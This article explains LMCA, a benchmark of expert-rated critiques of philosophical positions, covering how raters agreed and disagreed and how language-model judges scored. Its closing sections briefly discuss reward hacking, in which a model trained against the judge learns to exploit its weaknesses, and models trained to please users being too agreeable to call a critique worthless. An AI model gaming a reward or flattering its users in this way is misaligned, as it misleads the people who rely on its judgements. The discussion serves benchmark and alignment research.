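Anyone marking an essay will see its conclusion, but experts can also grade something smaller than an essay. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and their colleagues show experts a position and a single objection to it, and the experts score only the objection. The resulting dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), measures how well language models judge arguments, which requires human ratings good enough to compare the models with. The team therefore put a lot of work into finding out how much careful people agree about the quality of an objection, and why they sometimes disagree.

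### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

The project starts from the claim that arguments about contested questions are easier to grade than conclusions. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. If Alice defends utilitarianism, Bob could object that in some cases, such as deciding whether to sacrifice one person to save several, what seems right depends on more than the consequences. Or he could object that utilitarianism struggles when the amounts of good are infinite. Alice and Bob can agree that both objections are sensible, that the first is more central and that the second is harder to argue with, even if they still disagree about utilitarianism. Context also makes objections easier to grade. If Alice has said that she is considering only finite cases, the objection about infinity becomes nearly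 irrelevant.

Cooper and colleagues say the claim that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions is hard to justify theoretically. They observe instead that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often accept the same arguments as important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is fairly weak support, because two philosophers can agree that an argument belongs in a textbook but disagree about whether it works. Experiments by Deans-Browne and Singmann also provide evidence against the claim, since people's agreement with a political argument affected their ratings about three times as much as the argument's quality did. Arguments may well be easier to grade than conclusions, but most people still find it hard to grade them fairly.

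One item in the dataset shows how well expert rating can work. Its position text is an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The second is that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, presumably because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1. They didn't need to agree about the foundations of ethics to see that the second critique was better. But this example is close to a logic puzzle, and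 many other critiques appeal to values or intuitions.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a release of the dataset with about 50% more critiques than the one in the 2025 paper.

| | Paper, September 2025 | Release, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position texts | 442 | 560 |
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Critiques that Cooper did not rate | 5 | 16 |

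The positions cover decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety, among other topics. In the paper's version of the dataset, 168 positions come from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, and 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The team added some critiques that its best model judges disagreed on, which makes the dataset harder for models than a random sample of critiques.

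### Seven scores for one objection

The rubric has seven dimensions, each running from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the rater assesses |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it is arguing |
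| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

A critique's centrality is the proportion by which the position's probability would fall if the claim under attack were refuted. Suppose a position holds that Z is true if either X or Y is, and that X and Y are independent and each 50% likely. Z is then 75% likely. Refuting X would lower this to 50%, a fall of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. Strength is the proportion by which the critique should reduce belief in X for a reader who had found X compelling. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the extent to which the critique refutes the whole position. The rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, errors, clarity and padding to get the overall score.

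Raters often reach similar products of centrality and strength from different pairs of scores, because it is seldom clear exactly what a critique targets. One position text praises approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, because it lets voters be honest without thinking strategically. One critique of it is that a voter who likes A and B almost equally may still have to leave B off the ballot to help A win. Lukas Finnveden gave this critique a centrality of 0.34 and a strength of 0.94, while Chi Nguyen gave it 0.50 and 0.55. Their strength scores are far apart, but the products are 0.32 and 0.28. A rater who thinks the critique has a narrow target will find that target less important and the attack more successful. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the products, and their raters don't try to settle disagreements about strength or centrality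 alone.

Several rules in the rubric should make it harder to reward conformity. An appeal to authority gets no credit for strength, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" scores 0 as a critique of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical. Expert opinion is evidence about whether dualism is true, and the Bayesian grader in the previous section would use it, but it adds nothing to the argument. Raters must also ignore whether they already knew an objection, and imagine a reader who has never thought of any objections. A critique that merely expresses disagreement should get a low score.

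Other rules depend on the rater's own opinion. A rater who is unsure whether a statement in a critique is true should score its correctness by how likely they think it is to be true. For a claim that something is intuitive, the rater should combine their own intuition with a guess about the average person's. These instructions are reasonable, since it is hard to see what else a rater could use. But a one-boxer and a two-boxer who both follow them should give different correctness scores to a critique that asserts that taking both boxes is rational. Cooper and colleagues accept that where a critique simply disputes a contentious view, the ratings "essentially have to adjudicate these issues".

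If the position is an argument, the product of strength and centrality measures how much of the argument's force the critique removes, so a rater can judge the argument worthless and still accept its conclusion for other reasons. But if the position is a bare statement, a product of 1 means that the critique should take a reader from complete belief to none. A rater can't consistently give that score and still believe the statement, so grading a critique of a bare statement is hardly different from grading the statement itself.

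### Turning disagreement into a number

To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues use a loss, which is 0 when the ratings are identical and rises towards 1 as they move apart. Writing Δ for the difference between two raters' scores,

loss = 0.5·|Δ overall| + 0.2·|Δ (strength × centrality)| + 0.1·|Δ clarity| + 0.1·|Δ correctness| + 0.05·|Δ dead weight| + 0.05·|Δ single issue|

If the person whose ratings serve as the standard rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, the loss instead uses only clarity and the overall score, weighted equally, because someone who doesn't understand a critique can't reliably judge its strength.

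This loss penalises leniency. A rater who added 0.1 to every overall score would have a loss of at least 0.05 on each critique, even if they ranked all the critiques perfectly. The team's other measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, avoids this by using only the order in which a rater puts critiques of the same position. If the standard scores are 0.45 and 0.43, reversing the order gives an error of 0.02, a tie gives 0.01 and the right order gives zero. Reversing 0.9 and 0.1 would give an error of 0.8. The measure averages these errors over the pairs for each position, and then over positions. Epoch AI reports a third measure from the project's current leaderboard, the correlation between a model's overall scores and the experts' average, which constant leniency also doesn't affect. None of these measures can separate conformity from accuracy, since all of them use human ratings as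 the standard.

On ordinary items, Oesterheld's ratings had an average loss of 0.139 against Cooper's first ratings, over the 209 critiques both had rated. The average loss was 0.159 for Alexander Kastner and 0.151 for Nguyen. Half of the loss comes from the overall score, so a loss of 0.15 would fit a typical gap of perhaps 0.15 to 0.2 in that score. That gap is noticeable but much smaller than the difference between a good critique and a bad one.

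### Fifty-two critiques and eight hours of meetings

To examine agreement between raters more closely, the team had more people rate a random sample of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all of them, Lukas Gloor rated the first 43, and Finnveden rated the first 23. Nobody saw anyone else's ratings at this stage. Cooper didn't know which critiques belonged to the test, but the others usually did, so they may have rated those critiques more carefully than they normally would.

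The raters then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings, and some more time in writing, discussing their differences and revising their scores. In this adjudication by discussion, they were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the critique itself, such as a flaw they had overlooked, and not merely because others disagreed.

Cooper and colleagues used the average of everyone's final ratings as the standard and measured how far each rater was from it before and after the discussion. The table shows the range from the closest rater to the furthest.

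| Loss against the average final rating | 23 critiques that all six rated | All 52 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.064 to 0.149 | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Final ratings | 0.044 to 0.065 | 0.058 to 0.069 |

Almost all of the large disagreements ended with the raters within 0.3 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is still wide, but it would seldom change a critique's rating from good to bad. The raters' first ratings also put critiques of the same position in nearly the same order as the final average. The pairwise error was only 0.007 to 0.024, although the sample is too small for this figure to be precise.

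Some of the improvement did not come from discussion. Before the meetings, and before she saw other people's scores, Cooper rechecked most of her own ratings. Her loss fell from 0.123 to 0.077, and her final figure can't have been below 0.058, so she made most of her progress alone. She could consult the best model judges' ratings as she worked, but thought they helped much less than rechecking did. If so, a good part of the initial disagreement was carelessness, which a second reading can fix without anyone having to compromise.

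The first ratings also suggest that the group did not simply adopt one person's opinions. If everyone had copied one rater, that rater's first scores would have been almost identical to the final average. The closest rater's first scores were 0.081 away from it on the full set. Cooper, who had rated far more critiques than anyone else and might have carried the most authority, was among the farthest, at 0.123.

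### Freedom and the lack of money

Three large disagreements remained after all this. One concerned a position text's argument that poverty doesn't make people less free. According to the text, only active interference by others can restrict a person's freedom, so someone who lacks money is free to do things but unable to use that freedom.

The critique uses the example of two people without legs. One was born that way, while the other lives under a government that arbitrarily selects people to have their legs removed at birth. Under the position text's view, the first person is free to walk but lacks the means, whereas the second is not free to walk. According to the critique, this is counterintuitive because both people have lived under the same constraint for almost their entire lives and neither could have done anything about it. The critique's conclusion is that freedom depends on a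 person's situation and not on how they got there.

| | Cooper | Kastner | Nguyen | Oesterheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

All four agreed that the critique attacks something essential, and they mostly agreed that it is clear. They disagreed about whether it works, and Cooper and colleagues trace this to how compelling each person found the example. Someone who shares the intuition about the two people will think that the critique nearly refutes the position, while someone who doesn't will find little else in it. Comparing Oesterheld's scores with Cooper's gives

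0.5 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.61 = 0.396

which is more than five times the largest final loss in the rating test.

It is hard to say whether any of the raters were rewarding an expected answer. A person who already thinks that freedom means the absence of interference will probably find the example less persuasive, but may hold that view partly because such examples have never persuaded them. Cooper and colleagues also note that people's intuitions shape their conclusions and may in turn be shaped by them. So in this case, the raters still had to answer a smaller version of the contested question to score the argument.

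The case also shows how much a score can depend on the rater. The four overall scores average 0.63, but Cooper's is 0.35. If she had been the only rater, as she was for many critiques, the dataset would contain a mediocre score for an objection that three of her colleagues thought was good.

### What else the raters disagreed about

Most disagreements weren't like this. The biggest source of disagreements that the raters found hard to resolve was what a critique, or less often a position text, meant. For example, the raters disagreed about the main conclusion of one position text, a blog post by Oesterheld, so it was unclear how central a critique of one of its starting assumptions could be.

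Vague critiques caused a problem closely related to conformity. Sometimes a critique almost stated an objection that the rater already thought was good, and the rater had to decide whether the critique had made the point or whether they were filling it in themselves. Critiques by language models were often like this, and sometimes made a good point but misinterpreted it in the next sentence. A rater with the standard objection in mind could easily give credit for a half-stated version, while a rater who had never thought of the objection would see only a vague remark.

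Background knowledge raised a similar difficulty. One position text argues that selecting for a deaf child during IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. A critique appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is bad only if it is bad for someone. The selected child would not otherwise have existed, so it is not obvious that anyone is worse off. Many people find such views attractive, but philosophers know of serious objections to them. It was unclear whether raters should count those objections against the critique, since the position text doesn't mention them. The raters tried to strike a balance, but didn't always strike the same one.

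They also differed over how much detail a critique needs to refute a position, and over whether an objection was already "priced in", meaning that anyone holding the position would obviously have known about it. Another of the three lasting disagreements was of this kind. The position was that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households with compensation, and the critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Oesterheld gave the critique 0.13 overall, Nguyen 0.40, Cooper 0.45 and Kastner 0.70, an even wider spread than in the case about freedom.

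Some differences between raters were trivial. Raters had often just misjudged by eye what proportion of a critique was correct, and these cases were easy to fix. In the middle of the strength scale, between about 0.2 and 0.8, two raters could differ by up to 0.3 without finding a concrete reason. Differences near the ends of the scale, such as 0.01 versus 0.1, usually had a reason.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that differences over bottom-line conclusions caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation. This is encouraging for their main claim, but it relies on the raters' own account of why they disagreed. Koehler's scientists gave lower ratings to unwelcome studies without criticising them more harshly, so people don't always know, or don't always report, why they gave a rating. A rater's opinions can also affect their interpretation without being noticed. Someone who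 cares a great deal about personal choice may feel that the proposal on ethnic mixing leaves it out, while someone more sympathetic to the proposal may feel that its author must have weighed it. Both would say they disagreed about what the author had already taken into account.

The paper has more direct evidence from raters who held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct but largely agreed on the critique's strength. This is the crossed comparison that the first section recommended, and the result is encouraging, but it covers only one critique. A larger test would be fairly easy to run. Before rating critiques of a position, each rater could record how likely they think the position is to be true. The team could then check whether raters who reject a position give higher scores to critiques of it.

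### Correction or conformity

Losses fell after the meetings, but they would have fallen whatever ratings the raters had converged on. Suppose four raters start with overall scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If discussion brings them all to 0.8, each ends up exactly at the final average, and the same is true if it brings them all to 0.2. The final losses measure how closely the raters agreed by the end, not whether they had moved in the right direction.

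The losses also slightly understate how far each rater is from the others, because each rater's own score is part of the average. With n raters, the distance between one person's score and the average is (n − 1)/n times its distance from the average of the others. For four raters this factor is three quarters, so a final loss of 0.069 corresponds to roughly 0.092 against the other three. This doesn't change the overall results much, but a language model's loss isn't lowered in this way when the team compares it with the same average.

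Studying several groups makes it easier to tell whether discussion corrects errors or merely spreads opinions. For *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health and divided them into four panels, which assessed applications from the same pool of 25. Three reviewers in each panel scored an application before the meeting and again after discussing it, and then the whole panel scored it. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but allows for more than two raters.

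| Krippendorff's alpha | Reviewers' first scores | Reviewers' final scores | Whole panel's final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within panels | 0.090 | 0.553 | 0.665 |
| Between panels | 0.231 | 0.095 | −0.052 |

Each panel reached its own consensus, but the panels did not move closer to each other, as they should have if they had been discovering the applications' true merits. Two panels initially gave the same application an average score of 3.0, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). One panel's average stayed at 3.0. In the other, the three reviewers announced final scores of 4, the chair remarked that this was a very good score given the serious concerns they had raised, and all three changed their scores to 5.

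Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, so the decline in agreement between panels is uncertain, but the data show no sign of the increase the researchers had predicted. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) reports that in several earlier studies, discussion likewise raised agreement within groups but left agreement between groups unchanged or lower.

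Their own experiment tested one possible explanation, that people follow whoever speaks first. It covered 1,544 borderline papers at a large machine learning conference in 2020. The organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for half of the papers, and the most negative reviewer for the other half. The opener's opinion made no detectable difference to whether the conference accepted the paper. That is reassuring about one kind of conformity, but these reviewers wrote to each other online and did not know each other's names. A small group of colleagues in a meeting could influence one another in other ways.

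LMCA's raters probably did better than the grant panels. The health institutes' scale used adjectives such as "exceptional" and "outstanding" without defining the difference, so each panel had to decide what they meant. LMCA's rubric explains its scores at length. The grant panels spent about 15 minutes on each application, and their members were expected to stay within the range the three reviewers had announced or say openly that they hadn't. LMCA's raters were explicitly told not to defer to each other. But Cooper and colleagues had only one discussion group. To find out whether the discussion corrected errors, they would need to have a second group discuss the same critiques separately and then compare the two groups' final ratings.

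Ideally the second group would come from somewhere else. Four of the six raters now work together at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and have presumably read and discussed many of the same things. If the raters share an expectation about what a good objection looks like, comparing their ratings won't reveal it. They also wrote some of the critiques they rated. The rating form hid who had written each critique, but Cooper and colleagues say it was often obvious whether a language model had. They add that their own long critiques have a distinctive style and almost always get high scores. The critiques may deserve those scores, but readers who don't share the team's style might like them less. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

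Outsiders can't easily check the ratings because the team restricts access mainly to people and organisations it knows or can easily vouch for, according to its release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*. The dataset does preserve ratings from before and after discussion.

At least 609 of the paper's 951 critiques (64%) have a rating from Cooper alone. The other five raters can have covered at most 342, because their contributions overlap on the 52 test critiques. Cooper sometimes went back to her ratings when those of the best model judges differed sharply from hers. This can catch slips, but it could also pull her ratings towards those of the models that the dataset is supposed to test.

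Her judgement may be excellent, and the rating test gives some reason to think it is close to her colleagues'. But if she has an expected answer on some topic, it will bias hundreds of scores in the same direction, and averaging over more critiques won't remove the bias. The bias can also spread beyond the dataset. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training a language model to reproduce LMCA's expert ratings, with the eventual aim of using such judges to train other models. A model trained on these ratings will learn the raters' mistakes along with their good judgement, and its agreement with the raters will look like evidence that they were right.

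## Language models rating the same critiques

The Aunt Dahlia argument was easy for the experts to grade, but it led to one of the worst mistakes Cooper and colleagues saw from a model judge. The argument is meant to refute the view, which goes back to David Hume, that purely factual premises can never establish a moral conclusion. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true.

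One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". But the word appears only in a report of what somebody believes. A person who thinks nobody has any moral obligations can still accept that Aunt Dahlia believes in one, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. The first premise therefore makes no moral claim, and the critique fails. The moral claim is in the second premise, which the better critique targeted.

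Three experts gave this critique almost nothing. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, rated it as excellent.

| | Three experts | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 |

The model and the experts agreed about what the critique was attacking and how clear it was, and disagreed only about whether it worked. The gap between Opus 4 and Cooper on the previous section's loss is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73, about three times the model's average of 0.242.

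### A familiar objection

The standard way to attack an argument from "is" to "ought" is to look for an "ought" hidden in the premises. The critique does this by pointing to a premise that contains the word. Opus 4 described the supposed error as "a well-known fallacy" and rated the critique's strength at 0.9, even though its explanation also said that the premise "describes what someone believes", which is why the critique fails. This is what we would expect if Opus 4 matched the critique to a familiar objection without checking whether the objection applied.

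There are other explanations. The critique's conclusion is correct, since the experts also think that the argument fails to bridge the gap, and a judge that favours this conclusion might accept a bad reason for it. Cooper and colleagues explain the mistake more simply: the model didn't think very much. They call this a typical failure and found that changes to the prompt, such as adding examples, made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes. This is compatible with the first explanation, because a judge that doesn't check an argument can base its rating on little except what the argument resembles.

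Leniency may also have contributed. If a model gives high scores to most critiques, a 0.9 reveals little about how it handled this one. Cooper and colleagues also raise two general worries about how companies train models. Training a model to please its users could make it too agreeable to call a critique worthless, and safety training could make it reluctant to question widely accepted ideas, which include Hume's view.

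An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Suppose the argument is instead that Aunt Dahlia believes the bank is shut, all of her beliefs are true, and so the bank is shut. A critic objects that the first premise already states that the bank is shut. The critic makes the same mistake as before, but the topic is no longer tied to a famous fallacy. If a judge rejected this objection and accepted the one about "ought", familiarity would be the likely cause. If it accepted both, carelessness or leniency would be more likely. Until someone runs such a test on many arguments, the idea that the judge recognized a standard objection is only a plausible reading of one example.

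### The 2025 ranking

In September 2025 Cooper and colleagues ranked 42 models by weighted pairwise ranking error, which measures how badly a judge misorders critiques of the same position. They also measured the models' average loss. The models are all out of date now, but the comparison is still useful because the two measures sometimes rank the models differently.

| | Ranking error | Loss |
|---|---|---|
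| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.174 | 0.358 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | – |

Newer and larger models were generally better at ordering critiques, and GPT-5's error was less than half that of random ratings. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did no better than chance at ordering them, yet it had a slightly lower loss than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ordered them fairly well. The loss depends on how a judge uses the scale as well as on whether it can tell good critiques from bad. The experts' overall scores average only a little over 0.3, so a judge that gives low scores can have a fairly low loss even if it can't tell them apart. Only a few of the leading models had a smaller squared error on the overall score than a judge that gave every critique the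 average score.

GPT-5's ratings still differed more from the experts' ratings than the experts' ratings differed from each other. On the critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper had rated, GPT-5's average loss against Cooper's ratings was 0.208, while Oesterheld's was 0.139. In the test with 52 critiques, GPT-5's loss against the experts' average final rating was 0.169, while the highest loss for any expert's first ratings was 0.127.

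More surprisingly, extra reasoning barely helped. Some models can write a long private chain of reasoning before they answer, and companies had used this to make large gains in mathematics and programming. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models that differed in whether they used it. The ranking error was lower with extra reasoning in six pairs, higher in three and unchanged in one. No difference exceeded 0.015, which is less than the margin of error on most individual scores. Claude Sonnet 4's error rose from 0.098 to 0.112 with extra reasoning.

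The prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the versions without extra reasoning could write some out. The comparison therefore measures only the value of additional reasoning. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies trained models to reason at length mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that this skill didn't carry over to philosophy. The models may also have used the extra reasoning to defend their first impressions, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

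### Current scores and the ceiling of 85

Cooper and colleagues now combine LMCA with two other benchmarks in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA counts for 60% of the index. DTBench, which counts for 20%, uses only the decision theory questions with objectively correct answers. The last 20% comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's opinions are consistent with each other. For example, a model that considers "A and B" more likely than A alone has made a logical error, whatever A and B are. ACCoRD contains almost 14,000 consistency constraints, and the index uses the 567 that the team checked by hand.

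An index score of 0 means random guessing, and 100 means the highest possible score on all three benchmarks. As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6, give or take 2.1. The two smaller benchmarks contribute at most 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least (73.6 − 40) / 0.6 = 56 on LMCA. Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. The team updates the index as companies release new models, so the leader may have changed.

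The LMCA score is Epoch AI's reported correlation with the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Nobody expects a model to reach 100, because the experts' ratings contain errors that even an ideal judge could not predict. Cooper and colleagues used the agreement between raters to estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85, and they loosely expect models to start reaching that score around August 2027. An LMCA ceiling of 85 gives the whole index a ceiling of about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

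A standard calculation from test theory explains such a ceiling. Suppose a rating is the sum of a critique's true quality and a random error unrelated to quality. If differences in quality account for 72% of the variance in ratings and error accounts for the other 28%, a judge who knew the true quality exactly would have a correlation of √0.72 ≈ 0.85 with the ratings.

If all the raters overrate critiques that raise a certain kind of objection, the calculation counts this shared taste as quality. As an invented example, suppose true quality accounts for 62% of the variance, a shared taste for another 10%, and noise for 28%, all independent of each other. A judge who measured quality perfectly and didn't share the taste would have a correlation of √0.62 ≈ 0.79 and score 79. A judge who measured quality perfectly and then added the raters' taste would score 85. The benchmark would rank the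 second judge higher because of this bias. The raters' shared taste may be small, but the LMCA score doesn't measure it.

A model can also score highly for reasons that have little to do with the arguments. The critiques that models wrote are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the team wrote are nearly always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could do well just by picking up on differences like these. The index is especially vulnerable to this because it correlates scores across the whole dataset, which includes critiques of different positions by different kinds of author.

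### A judge trained on the experts' ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an experiment from August 2026, shows how much a model can gain from a few hundred ratings. The researchers used Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Instead of having the model write out its reasoning, they asked for a single digit from 0 to 9 and looked at the probability p(d) that the model assigned to each digit d. The rating is the average

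rating = Σ d · p(d)

A model can compute this in one pass through its network, so it takes little computing power and the result is the same every time. It also makes training easier, because the experts had recorded their scores but rarely their reasons, and the researchers therefore had few good examples of written reasoning for the model to imitate.

For each critique, the researchers built a target distribution q(d), a bell curve over the ten digits centred on the expert's rating y:

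q(d) ∝ exp(−(d − y)² / 2σ²)

They then trained the model to minimise the cross-entropy −Σ q(d) log p(d), which is lowest when p matches q. With the spread σ, near misses add little to the loss and large misses add a lot, which suits uncertain ratings. Training the model to match only the average would have been riskier, because the model could produce an average of 4.5 by giving half its probability to 0 and half to 9.

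The researchers first checked that leaving out written reasoning wouldn't matter much. Before training, Qwen's ranking error was 0.1082 when it gave only a single digit and 0.0997 when it wrote out its reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning cut the error by 23%, from 0.0651 to 0.0501, so it may help strong models more in 2026 than it did in 2025. This was a small test, and the two models' single-step ratings came from slightly different procedures. Still, Qwen's rating of a critique was apparently almost settled before it wrote anything. This is a reason to be cautious about Opus 4's explanation for its 0.9, because a model's written reasons may have had little influence on its score.

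The researchers split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways. In all five, training lowered the model's error on critiques it had not seen. Training closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 and often brought the model level with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers trained one of the five versions for longer.

| Ranking error on unseen critiques | Before training | After 3 rounds | After 12 rounds |
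|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

The longer training halved the error, although it used only 262 critiques instead of 343. The researchers conclude that models have more ability to judge arguments than they normally display. The model probably didn't learn philosophy from 262 ratings, but it could also have learned the raters' tastes. The test can't distinguish learned tastes from existing ability, because the same people rated the unseen critiques.

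The clearest gains came on bad critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the experts had rated at 0.1 or below.

| Worthless critiques | Number | Mean score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the model gave top marks to 29% of the worthless critiques by models and 10% of those by people. With samples this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 35 percentage points. On average, the model overrated even the human-written critiques by more than half the scale, so most of the overrating did not depend on who wrote them. The ranking error is better evidence of improvement than the zeros in the last column. A judge that simply learned to give lower scores would also stop awarding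 0.9, but lowering every score equally would leave the ranking error unchanged.

One explanation for the gap is that the untrained model took fluent, confident writing as a sign of quality. The way the critiques were selected may also have contributed. Besides critiques that had divided their best model judges, Cooper and colleagues included some model-written ones that those judges had rated highly, sometimes wrongly. The worthless critiques that passed this filter were therefore more likely than average to fool a model judge, even if model judges have no preference for writing by models. The researchers think this effect was fairly weak, partly because nobody had selected critiques to fool Qwen in particular. It would still matter to the extent that Qwen makes the same mistakes as those judges.

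The researchers had the trained model rate reworded critiques to test whether it had only learned to recognise a style. It kept its advantage over the untrained model. The Mandarin results were less consistent, and the trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of the five versions. The researchers suspect this was partly because they stopped training too early. They tried longer training only on a version that had already improved in Mandarin, where it lowered the error much further.

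These tests rule out memorisation of particular phrases, but they can't rule out recognition of standard objections, because rewording an objection doesn't change what it claims. The mistaken objection "Premise 1 already contains an 'ought'", for example, would be just as familiar in Mandarin. Rewording also hardly changed the untrained model's ratings, and this stability extended to its mistakes as well as its good judgements, even though it gave worthless critiques an average of about 0.7.

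### Turning ratings into rewards

The researchers suggest using such judges to train other models to argue better. A model would write critiques, the judge would score them, and training would make high-scoring critiques more likely. Cooper and colleagues already have one model write a new critique of an LMCA position and another rate it after seeing the rubric and the experts' ratings of existing critiques. They report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate.

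A judge that is accurate on ordinary critiques may still work poorly for training another model. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge, meaning that the model would learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. They had not yet trained a model this way, but the figures above suggest how it could happen. If a judge gives 0.9 or more to 29% of worthless critiques, a model that writes eight of them has a 94% chance of getting at least one score that high, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent. Training would then reinforce whatever earned that critique its score.

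The trained judge made no such mistakes on the 58 critiques by models, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. At that rate, fifty attempts would have a 92% chance of producing at least one mistake. Training can involve far more than fifty attempts, and it would also produce critiques unlike any the judge had seen.

Conformity makes this worse, because it may be easier to learn than quality. In the toy formula from the first section, the score was 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × conformity. Suppose the same amount of training can raise either quality by 0.1 or conformity by 0.3. The first would add 0.06 to the score and the second 0.12, so training would favour conformity even though the judge gives more weight to quality. A biased reward therefore changes what the model writes next, in addition to misjudging what it has already written.

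### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

This matters more if people will one day rely on AI systems to answer philosophical questions, as Joe Carlsmith argues they will in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. He describes much of philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. People test a general account, such as a definition of knowledge, against their intuitions about particular cases, and revise one or the other until they fit. An AI system that tries to be honest or to avoid manipulating people would have to do something similar, because it would meet situations that no human has faced.

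Carlsmith uses "human-like philosophy" to mean the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He doesn't call it correct philosophy, because he thinks there may be no objectively correct way to do some of it, particularly ethics. This complicates the contrast between conformity and accuracy, because if there is no independent truth about a question, matching human judgement is partly the goal. But the judgement to match is what people would think after careful reflection, which may be quite different from a rating based on five minutes' reading. Cooper's own ratings changed a good deal when she simply rechecked them. Carlsmith also accepts that different people might reach different views on reflection, and he leaves open whose views should count.

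He separates the capability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI systems will probably acquire the capability by default, so he worries more about the disposition. His case rests on argument, apart from modest evidence for the distinction from the trained judge, where a little training brought out much better performance than the model had shown before.

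Part of that argument is that philosophy may be unusually hard to evaluate. Nobody can check a new forecast yet, but researchers can grade old ones to see which methods worked. Philosophers, especially in ethics, never get that feedback, and even if they come to agree, they could be wrong. An AI system might also foresee that it can get opposite answers from a person by wording a question differently. It then can't find out what counts as manipulation just by asking, because its choice of wording may already be manipulative.

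One reply is that philosophy is a special case of a general problem. Any reward based on human approval favours answers that look good, whether about ethics or economic policy, so researchers should work on making rewards accurate in general. Carlsmith partly agrees, since he sees the challenge as mostly continuous with getting other hard-to-check research from AI. But a general solution would have to carry over from questions with checkable answers to those without. The 2025 finding about extra reasoning is some evidence that this doesn't happen automatically, although the newer result for Opus 4.8 is more encouraging.

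Carlsmith also warns against exaggerating the stakes. People often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster, and an AI system doesn't need sophisticated ethics to know that it shouldn't kill everyone. His proposals include collecting excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, having the best human evaluators judge such reasoning, and developing tools to inspect how a model reached its answer. LMCA is an early attempt at the second. Such tools might have shown whether Opus 4 had assessed the premise in Aunt Dahlia or only recognised the objection.

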